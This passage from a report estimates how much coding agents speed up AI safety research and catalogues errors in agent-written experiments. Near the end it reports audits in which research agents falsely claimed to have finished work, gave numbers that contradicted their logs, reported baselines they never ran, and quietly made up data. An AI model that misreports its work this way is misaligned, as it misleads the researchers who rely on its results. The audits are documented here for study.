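A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will find a saving of 5%. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 19.1 with AI, a saving of about 50%.

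METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), tries to estimate the size of this bias. TFD found a saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled the high end of the sample, which raised the overall saving to 20%. TFD acknowledges that this is a rough guess, because the trial has no data on the missing tasks. If many of them were like the 20-hour task, 20% would still be too low.

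### METR's own staff

METR's study of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 provides the most relevant evidence for safety research, because its seven subjects work at an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. For each person and day, the author calculated a time savings factor:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

Time spent with AI was measured as the number of ten-minute windows in the day in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. For the time without AI, one model summarised each transcript and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output. GPT-5 was instructed to leave out failed and abandoned work, setting up agents, and fixing trivial bugs that an agent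 had introduced.

The author checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated eight sessions from the resulting code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimate was usually within a factor of two to three of the human one, and more often above it than below. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a threefold saving from a fivefold one.

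The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once the author allowed for variation between days. The table gives the central estimate for each person, and its count of agents includes subagents.

| Staff member | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average agents running at once | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.7 | 11.6 |
| B | 4.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| C | 3.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
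| E | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Multiplying A's hours by A's factor gives about 130 hours of unassisted work per day. Nobody would have done that much work by hand, so Claude Code can't have saved A 120 hours a day. The factor measures how much work the output represents, not how many hours a person gets back.

Much of the output would not have existed without AI. The staff member said they wouldn't otherwise have done three and a half of the eight code changes in the sample, which made up about 47% of the time all eight were estimated to take without AI. The sample is tiny and comes from one person, but Anthropic's survey of its own staff also found that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened.

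This is one reason the author calls the factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. Another is that the judge's estimates tended to be high, partly because it counted work as successful when a person quit without complaining. Its estimates also assumed a generic engineer, whereas staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would finish faster. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, every estimate was below the study's central one.

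Time spent on other work lowers the overall factor. If a researcher codes with Claude Code for four hours at a factor of four and spends four hours in meetings, they do 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, for an overall factor of 2.5. The coding factor is only a rough upper bound on the overall factor because AI could help even more with work outside Claude Code, although the author doubts that it did for these seven people.

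The ten-minute windows also introduce error. Someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing adds little or nothing to the measured time, so careful reviewers can look faster than they are. But a message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes.

A's high factor may come partly from running agents in parallel. A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, leaves some agents to run for one to three hours or more, and often has over ten terminal sessions open. METR timed one task at a time in its trials, so it may have missed some of this gain. But the extra tasks A can run in parallel may be less valuable than the ones A would have chosen first.

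### Speed gain and value gain

The speed gain is how many times faster someone does a given set of tasks with AI than without it. The value gain is how many times more valuable their total output is. They differ because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster.

In an example adapted from METR (2026), a researcher spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code, with or without AI. A document takes one hour either way, but a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The researcher therefore finishes four documents a day in both cases, while using AI increases the number of code changes from 0.8 to four.

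- On the old day's tasks, the speed gain is 1.67, because eight hours of work now takes 4.8 hours.
- On the new day's tasks, the speed gain is 3, because the eight hours of work would have taken 24 hours by hand.
- The value gain is 2.24 if the value of a day's output is √(documents × code changes), which rises from √(4 × 0.8) to √(4 × 4).

METR shows that the value gain normally lies between the two speed gains. The speed gain on the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up, while the gain on the new tasks includes work that the researcher wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand. A different formula for value would give a different number between 1.67 and 3. The ordering assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value and that they know how much AI speeds up each task, but the early 2025 trial gives good reason to doubt that they know this.

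METR's staff call something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saving implies. Kwa gives examples from METR, including drawing a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for a single sanity check. In the sycophancy experiment, an interactive dashboard for the 27 runs might take 20 hours by hand and one hour with an agent. That is a 20-fold speed gain, but a plain table of nine averages might have been just as useful.

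Kwa argues that such work still has some value. If a researcher chooses to spend an hour on the dashboard, that hour should be worth at least as much as an hour of writing important code by hand. Most people at METR work less than 25 times faster with agents on these tasks, so each hour of unassisted work that the agent replaces should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of important code. This assumes that people choose sensibly, and Kwa notes that they may also build things for fun.

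Work that takes little effort can also be valuable. A researcher who has to set up the nine control runs on ordinary conversation by hand might skip them. If an agent makes them quick enough to include, the experiment supports a stronger claim. A time savings factor doesn't measure the difference in value between those runs and the dashboard.

### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. One asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. For one of the value questions, respondents also gave estimates for other years, with medians of 1.3x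 for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

METR expected the speed gain to exceed the gain in value and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the rest on work that AI doesn't speed up. The speed gain for the week is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website adds little value.

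The answers may well be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported a value gain of at least 10 on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Kwa says Anthropic's staff reported a median output gain of 4 in March 2026, but thinks readers should discount such reports.

METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group in the survey. They know about the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they could also have overcorrected, or their work may simply benefit less from AI. The last possibility matters for safety research because their work is probably more similar to safety research than most respondents' work is.

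### Measuring code instead of hours

Other researchers examine the code people produce instead of asking them about their own productivity. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request (a change accepted into the shared code) would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day they worked on a merged change.

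The share of those days with at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7% to 25%. The estimates are noisy, and the highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the hours as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

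*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

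Some of that rise happened for reasons that affected everyone at the company. To account for this, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as developers used it more. The causal effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive people may use it more.

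The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. This helps explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, where the projects were ten years old on average. The median pull request in He and colleagues' study also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the higher total by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

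Larger changes don't necessarily do more, because AI can write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa estimates that developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. This correction is uncertain because it comes from ten developers using much older models.

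### Specifying, steering and reviewing

The most recent of these studies, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), analysed a survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, including AI ones. The survey asked about the drawbacks of agents as well as the time they saved. Technical staff evaluated the two main coding agents, and in 91% of the evaluations they reported that the agent had saved time that week. The median saving was 10 hours.

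Saving 10 hours a week is compatible with a speed gain of 3 on individual tasks. If an engineer spends 5 hours a week using an agent for work that would take 15 hours by hand, the speed gain on that work is 3 and the saving is 10 hours. If AI makes no difference to the other 35 hours of a 40-hour week, the engineer does 50 hours' worth of work in 40, an overall speed gain of 1.25.

Among the JetBrains staff who described how they had lost time, 49% mentioned wrong or poor output, 21% prompting and steering, and 18% checking. Some said that prompting and reviewing could take more time than the agent saved. About 31% of technical users found work with agents more mentally demanding, while 51% found it less demanding.

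The sycophancy experiment takes up the researcher's time in the same ways. Suppose the evaluation harness would take 16 hours to write by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends two hours on the specification, one hour answering questions and correcting mistakes, and three hours reading the code and a sample of raw answers. The speed gain is 16 ÷ 6, or about 2.7. A researcher who skips the reading gets a speed gain of 5.3 and may not notice that the model under test is grading its own answers.

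Coding agents can also take up other people's time. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. The question about hours saved didn't include that time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. The company kept up partly by having AI review most of its code, so its gain in output came with less human checking.

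JetBrains staff also described work they would not have done without the agent. Of 44 such descriptions, 36% involved unfamiliar code or technology, and 25% were tasks that people would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. When asked what their week's work with the agent had produced, staff chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value" in 59% of responses. A normal week of research produces the same kind of result, so this may be less of a concern for researchers than for a software company.

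Agent use was only weakly related to output. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits (saved sets of code changes). But commits don't measure planning, analysis and other work that agents help with.

### The measurements compared

| Study | People and period | What it measured | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 19% more time with AI | Out of date; unusually hard setting for AI |
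| METR's follow-up trial | 57 open-source developers, from August 2025 | Time on randomly assigned tasks | 18% less for returning developers, 4% less for new ones | Too low |
| METR's transcript study | 7 METR staff, January 2026 | Estimated time without AI, divided by time with it | 1.5 to 13 times | Too high as a productivity gain |
| METR's survey | 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Self-reported gains | Speed 3 times, value 1.4 to 2 times | Probably too high |
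| Epoch AI | 41 Codex contributors, April 2025 to June 2026 | Days with at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work | From 2% to 8% of days | Too high as time saved |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company, January 2024 to April 2026 | Pull requests per developer | 1.46 times | Uncertain; unusually favourable company |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Technical staff at JetBrains, mid-2026 | Self-reported hours saved | Median of 10 hours a week | Probably too high |

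The 2026 estimates that come closest to covering a person's whole output are fairly similar. He and colleagues' main estimate is a factor of 1.46, the survey's value gains are 1.4 to 2, and saving ten hours in a 40-hour week implies 1.25. The larger figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI. A factor of roughly 1.25 to 2 is a reasonable guess for technical work in the first half of 2026, though two of the three sources are self-reports and the third counts only pull requests. People who run many agents may gain considerably more.

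### Hours freed in a safety team

Nobody has measured how many hours coding agents save a team that runs safety experiments, or how the team uses those hours. METR's transcript study comes closest, but it excluded work that staff did without Claude Code and didn't track what they did with the time they saved.

A researcher who saves ten hours on the sycophancy experiment could read more raw answers, add the nine control runs, build the dashboard, start another project or go home. The time saved is the same in each case, but the benefit to the research is very different. The developers in He and colleagues' study don't seem to have worked less. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

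Saving working time may also not shorten a project much, since the 18-hour sweep takes as long as before. The researcher can use the ten hours only if there is something else worth doing in the meantime.

METR recommends that AI companies ask managers and productivity researchers about the value of employees' work rather than relying on employees' estimates of their own speed. After completing a project, a safety team could similarly list what it produced and ask which experiments it would have dropped without agents. This would separate time saved on planned experiments from time spent on new ones, which existing measurements mostly combine.

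## How much more research does faster engineering produce?

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it four times as fast, the researcher can produce about 1.6 to 2.5 times as much research, depending on how far extra code can replace reading, thinking and the rest of the job. This multiple is called researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as doubling the researcher's speed at everything, from debugging to meetings, with the same computing power.

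### Fixed proportions

In the simplest case, every study needs the same amount of coding and the same amount of other work. Let b be the share of a researcher's time that went on coding before agents, and g the number of times faster coding has become. A study that used to take one unit of time now takes b/g for the coding and 1 − b for everything else, so:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

Suppose the sycophancy experiment takes 40 hours of work, 20 of them coding. If agents make coding four times as fast, the coding takes five hours and the whole experiment takes 25, for an uplift of 40/25, or 1.6. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, the other 20 hours would remain. The uplift therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − b), where b is the share of time originally spent coding. That limit is 2 here, and about 3.3 for a researcher who used to spend 70% of the time coding.

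Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into it: as staff produced more code, human code review became a new bottleneck.

### When code can replace other work

Faster coding also changes how people do research. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the time needed to write a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by σ percent. Kwa compares a low elasticity to left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and a high one to butter and margarine.

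The general formula in Kwa's note is:

uplift = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Setting σ to 0 gives the fixed-proportions formula. The expression is undefined at σ = 1, but it approaches g^b as σ approaches 1. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas case. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time to produce the most value. The table uses b = 0.5 and g = 4.

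| Elasticity | Time spent coding afterwards | Code produced | Other work done | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 times | Unchanged | 2.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 6.4 times | 0.4 times | 2.5 |

At an elasticity of 0, each sycophancy experiment still needs 20 hours of choosing measures, reading answers and interpreting results, but the researcher finishes eight experiments in the time five used to take.

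At 1, the researcher does as much reading and thinking as before but four times as much coding. The extra code might add the nine control runs, a second measure of sycophancy and several more models. That makes the research twice as valuable.

At an elasticity of 2, researchers can replace much of their thinking with code. A researcher can have agents try 50 data mixes and keep the best, instead of working out which is likely to help. This is reasonable if the score can be trusted, so the elasticity is probably higher for outcome-gradable problems. But more code does little to help the researcher judge whether the 500 test questions resemble the situations that matter.

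### What eight times as much code implies

Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research, and the speed gain in coding is also uncertain. Kwa therefore starts from the average amount of code merged per person at Anthropic, which was flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

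If M is the increase in code output, the same model implies that:

M = g^σ / uplift^(σ − 1)

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, each elasticity determines one coding speed and one uplift. The last column of the table shows the model's result if we instead knew that coding was eight times as fast.

| Elasticity | Coding speed implied by 8 times the code | Uplift | Uplift if coding speed were known to be 8 times |
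|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 2.56 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.83 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.91 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 3.07 | 5.7 |

Code output narrows down the answer better than coding speed does because it also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without more thinking, researchers would spend less time coding, and output could rise eightfold only if coding had become enormously faster. If code could easily replace thinking, they would spend more time coding, and a modest speed gain would be enough to produce the same rise. Both cases lead to about the same research uplift.

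The close agreement is partly luck, because the first-order effect of the elasticity disappears when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is near 8. If the true increase were a factor of 4.4, the uplift would still fall in a fairly narrow range, from about 2.0 to 2.2, for elasticities between 0.5 and 2.

The eightfold figure also rules out very low elasticities. With fixed proportions and b = 0.5, code output could at most double. At an elasticity of 0.3, researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

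### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a chart or log viewer more than writing the scoring rule that the whole experiment depends on. Kwa's second model therefore divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes parts. It assumes that each is a poor substitute for the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If agents make writing low-stakes code eight times as fast, writing high-stakes code becomes only twice as fast.

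Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. An eightfold increase in total lines then implies about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The value of all the code rises about 6.2 times instead of eight, and the uplift is √6.2, or about 2.5. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before agents, the uplift is between 2.33 and 2.66.

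Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, and Kwa thinks it is probably above 2. This estimate covers only the effect of coding agents. If AI also made everything else 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the simple model would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Why the estimate may be too high

The first of three objections that Kwa takes seriously is that AI may write more lines of code for the same purpose. A correction based on METR's 2025 trial reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 times, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of only 1.84 to 2.08.

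Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold increase in code per person at Anthropic. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. But researchers who produce code faster than they can read it may let it become more bloated.

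The second objection is that people write code they barely need, such as the dashboard for the 27 runs. The model already gives extra code less value when the elasticity is low, but there may be more of this code than it predicts. The third is that people don't always spend their time where it helps research most. They may code with agents because it is fun or convenient, or because the company encourages it. This would undermine the main advantage of using code output, since the calculation treats researchers' choices as evidence of what is valuable.

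Changes in who counts as a contributor could also distort the figure. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding. Kwa considers this unlikely.

The estimate is one researcher's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. In the simple model, that gives an uplift of √2.5, or about 1.6. Redwood Research's estimate in April was similar, and Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, also made a similar estimate. The gap between 1.6 and 2.5 therefore comes mostly from disagreement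 about how much of the new code is useful.

### Adding computing power

Research also needs chips to run experiments, and faster coding doesn't provide more of them. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

overall speed gain = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5 makes it about 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. So Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

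The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt's best guess in Redwood Research's April post was that a fourfold uplift would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, whereas this formula gives 2.14. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one attempt to estimate how well labour and experimental computing power substitute for each other, whose findings it describes as inconclusive. If the two are poor substitutes, a large uplift would add less than the formula predicts.

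Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that labour still matters when computing power is fixed. They imagine a company that uses as much computing power in total as today's labs but has far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect more and faster researchers to help. The argument is good evidence that extra labour has some value, but it doesn't show how much, because halving a team could slow progress more than doubling it would speed progress up.

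### Is safety research less limited by compute?

Safety research is probably less limited by computing power than capabilities research is, at least outside the frontier labs, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly. The forecaster who expected capabilities research to speed up first rated every area of safety research as more limited by labour than any area of capabilities research, but those ratings are rough judgments.

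Spending gives another way to estimate the difference. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that if an organisation buys the cheapest combination of inputs for its research, the exponent on each input equals its share of spending. If a small safety group spends $200,000 on salaries and $20,000 on chips, the exponent for labour is about 0.91, and an uplift of 2.83 makes its research about 2.6 times as fast. For frontier models, they cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the development cost. With an exponent of one third, the same uplift makes progress only 1.4 times as fast.

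Capabilities researchers need many large experiments to find out whether a change helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. By contrast, the sycophancy sweep needs 54 chip-hours, which would cost $162 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Even a safety project that took Anthropic's agents 800 hours used only about $18,000 of computing power.

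The agents also need computing power. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. A safety researcher who used agents that heavily would spend more on them in a day than on the whole sweep.

Some safety projects depend much more on computing power. Training a frontier model to test a safety method can cost as much as capabilities work, and a safety team inside a lab may have to compete for chips. Larger experiments also take longer, which is partly why the estimated speedup for the team working on parameter decomposition fell when the team moved from toy models to real ones. By contrast, according to a second-hand account from a commenter on Redwood Research's blog, Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers, thinks AI already makes his mentees' projects much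 faster.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A safety team could easily ask itself the same question to estimate how much computing power limits its progress. A team that would gain almost nothing from more chips can expect most of its researchers' productivity gains to show up in its results.

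### How much code becomes finished software

Evidence from software development suggests that much of the gain in writing code does not carry through to finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people share and review code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared changes in their output.

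The table shows the effects of agents that work alongside a developer, such as Claude Code, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

A 741% increase means about 8.4 times as many lines of code, close to Anthropic's figure. Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of about 2.9, but these developers published only 1.2 times as many releases. When the effects of autocomplete and more autonomous agents are included, commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%.

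Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs. Under their estimates, even unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

Their elasticity can't simply replace Kwa's. They measure how well earlier output replaces human effort within one stage, holding effort at later stages fixed. Kwa measures how well code replaces all other research work, and lets researchers move time between the two. In Kwa's model, if the elasticity were 0.25, Anthropic's staff would have to write code about 270 times faster to produce eight times as much code.

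Releases are also an imperfect comparison for research. A release may contain more than it used to, just as a safety study may include more controls, and a count would miss either improvement. The data come mainly from public projects, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The study is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper and has not been peer-reviewed. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure finished research by merged code.

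A larger number of safety papers could leave the field with few additional results that people use. For comparison, the number of new iPhone apps rose from about 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users just haven't found them.

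### Can faster research sustain itself?

Faster research can produce better models, which speed up research further. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure model capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs about 1% less computing power to reach the same ability, raises the index by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must therefore add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

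The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive by the end of that period. If that is right and AI had no effect at the start, their productivity grew about 9% per point. That figure is probably inflated, and it is still below the threshold. Using Kwa's 2.5-fold uplift instead gives about 6% per point. Total research effort would grow even less, because it also includes computing power.

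These are averages over a period in which agents improved a great deal, so the most recent gain could be larger. The threshold is also uncertain, because it rests partly on estimates of algorithmic progress from 2024 and research effort may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

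## What errors do agent-written experiments contain, and what catches them?

The most damaging errors in agent-written experiments produce no error message. For example, the code runs but scores the answers wrongly, or the report attributes one run's result to another. These errors do more harm than a crash, which delays the researcher by some hours, because they lead to believable false claims that other people may act on. If a study wrongly reports that a training method reduces sycophancy, a company might adopt the method and stop looking for one that works.

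Liu points out that a bug in safety code can also look like a property of the model. For example, a researcher might test whether a safeguard stops a model from learning to cheat for reward, but a bug sets every reward to zero. The model doesn't learn to cheat because it has no reward to learn from, so the safeguard appears to work.

### A scoring error that looks like a result

A limit on answer length can distort a sycophancy score in the same way as the timed-out requests described earlier, except that it may affect only the fine-tuned model. Suppose the harness stops every answer after 200 tokens. The starting model answers briefly and never reaches the limit. After fine-tuning on examples of polite disagreement, the model discusses both sides before giving a verdict, and the limit cuts off 15% of its answers before they reach one. The scorer looks for a sentence that endorses the user's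 false belief, finds none in these answers, and counts them as not sycophantic.

Fine-tuning hasn't changed how often the model endorses the false belief. Without the length limit, it would still do so on 200 of the 500 questions, or 40%. But the limit cuts off 75 answers, and if 40% of those would also have endorsed the belief, the scorer misses 30 endorsements and reports 34%.

A drop of six percentage points is easy to believe when the standard error of a single score is about 2.2. Running three seeds makes the wrong number look more reliable instead of exposing the error, because all three fine-tuned models write longer answers and show the drop.

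Leaving out the 75 cut-off answers may not fully correct the score. If they endorse the false belief at the same rate as the rest, 170 of the remaining 425 answers endorse it, which is the correct 40%. But answers that end in agreement might run longer. If 45 of the 75 would have endorsed the belief, only 155 of the remaining 425 do, or about 36%, and much of the false gain remains. Raising the length limit and generating the answers again is safer.

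The same bug could hide a real gain if the starting model wrote the longer answers. Researchers would probably find it sooner in that case, because people tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

### Seven kinds of error

| Error | How it could appear in the sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|
| Faulty scoring | The scorer counts cut-off answers as disagreement |
| Wrong prompt format | The harness omits the markers that show where the user's message ends, so the model continues the message instead of answering it |
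| Leaked test data | Some of the 500 test questions also appear in the training examples |
| Unfair baseline | The agent tries nine settings for the new method but only one wording of the instruction to correct users' mistakes |
| Selection | The report gives the best of the 27 runs as if it were typical |
| Silent fallback | The program can't load the test file, makes up 50 questions and carries on |
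| Overclaiming | The report describes three seeds per setting, but two of the runs never finished |

Liu reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked low on one benchmark because the scoring script accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". A safety test that detects refusals only by the word "cannot" has the same weakness, since it will miss "I will not help you".

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found silent fallbacks in two systems that carry out whole research projects. The researchers invented a classification task, so that no model could have seen it before, and supplied the data. In one run, Agent Laboratory used only part of the data and scored slightly above what should have been possible. In another, it made up its own data and logged faster prototyping as the reason. It disclosed neither change in the resulting papers. The AI Scientist v2 did similar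 things in several runs. Both systems used models that are now well out of date.

In the worst documented cases of unfair baselines, an agent reports results for baselines it never ran. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that Kimi Code, a coding agent, sometimes did this.

### How often agents misreport their work

The largest recent audit is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026), in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed the research directions and set the success criteria. GPT-6 Astra then compared each of the 135 submissions with its code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check.

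The paper and the code didn't match in 90 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and agents falsely claimed to have completed work in 68. Less often, agents used held-out data during development (23 submissions) or misreported the baseline (15). Only two submissions presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

Many of the mismatches were small. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same submissions. They describe one paper that reported 400 passes through the training data where the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten seeds where the agent had run nine. They also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files but were reported as something else. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another credited its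 new method with the baseline's score. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are real values misreported in this way.

We can't infer a 15% failure rate in the sycophancy experiment from these figures, because the agents worked without a supervisor and the strict audit failed any submission with even one failed item. The result also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 in a different set-up, 12 passed, compared with six under the original judge, GPT-6 Astra. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra simply favoured its own company's models.

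Error rates differ greatly between agents. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and Claude Opus 5 on none. In the earlier study where Kimi Code reported baselines it hadn't run, the paper disagreed with the code or results in 77% of Kimi Code's submissions, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on the six-day experiment with two unpublished papers described earlier. Human reviewers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved to the repository, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. This surprised the reviewers, and seven of 11 people surveyed had expected the agents to pick out favourable results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents oversell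 their work, but they show that agents don't always do so.

### Cheap searches and hidden choices

Agents also make it easy to try many versions of an analysis, and the best of many versions usually looks better than it is. Suppose fine-tuning has no effect on sycophancy, and each setting's average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The best of nine settings will then appear to lower sycophancy by about 2.2 points on average, and the best of 50 by about 3.4 points.

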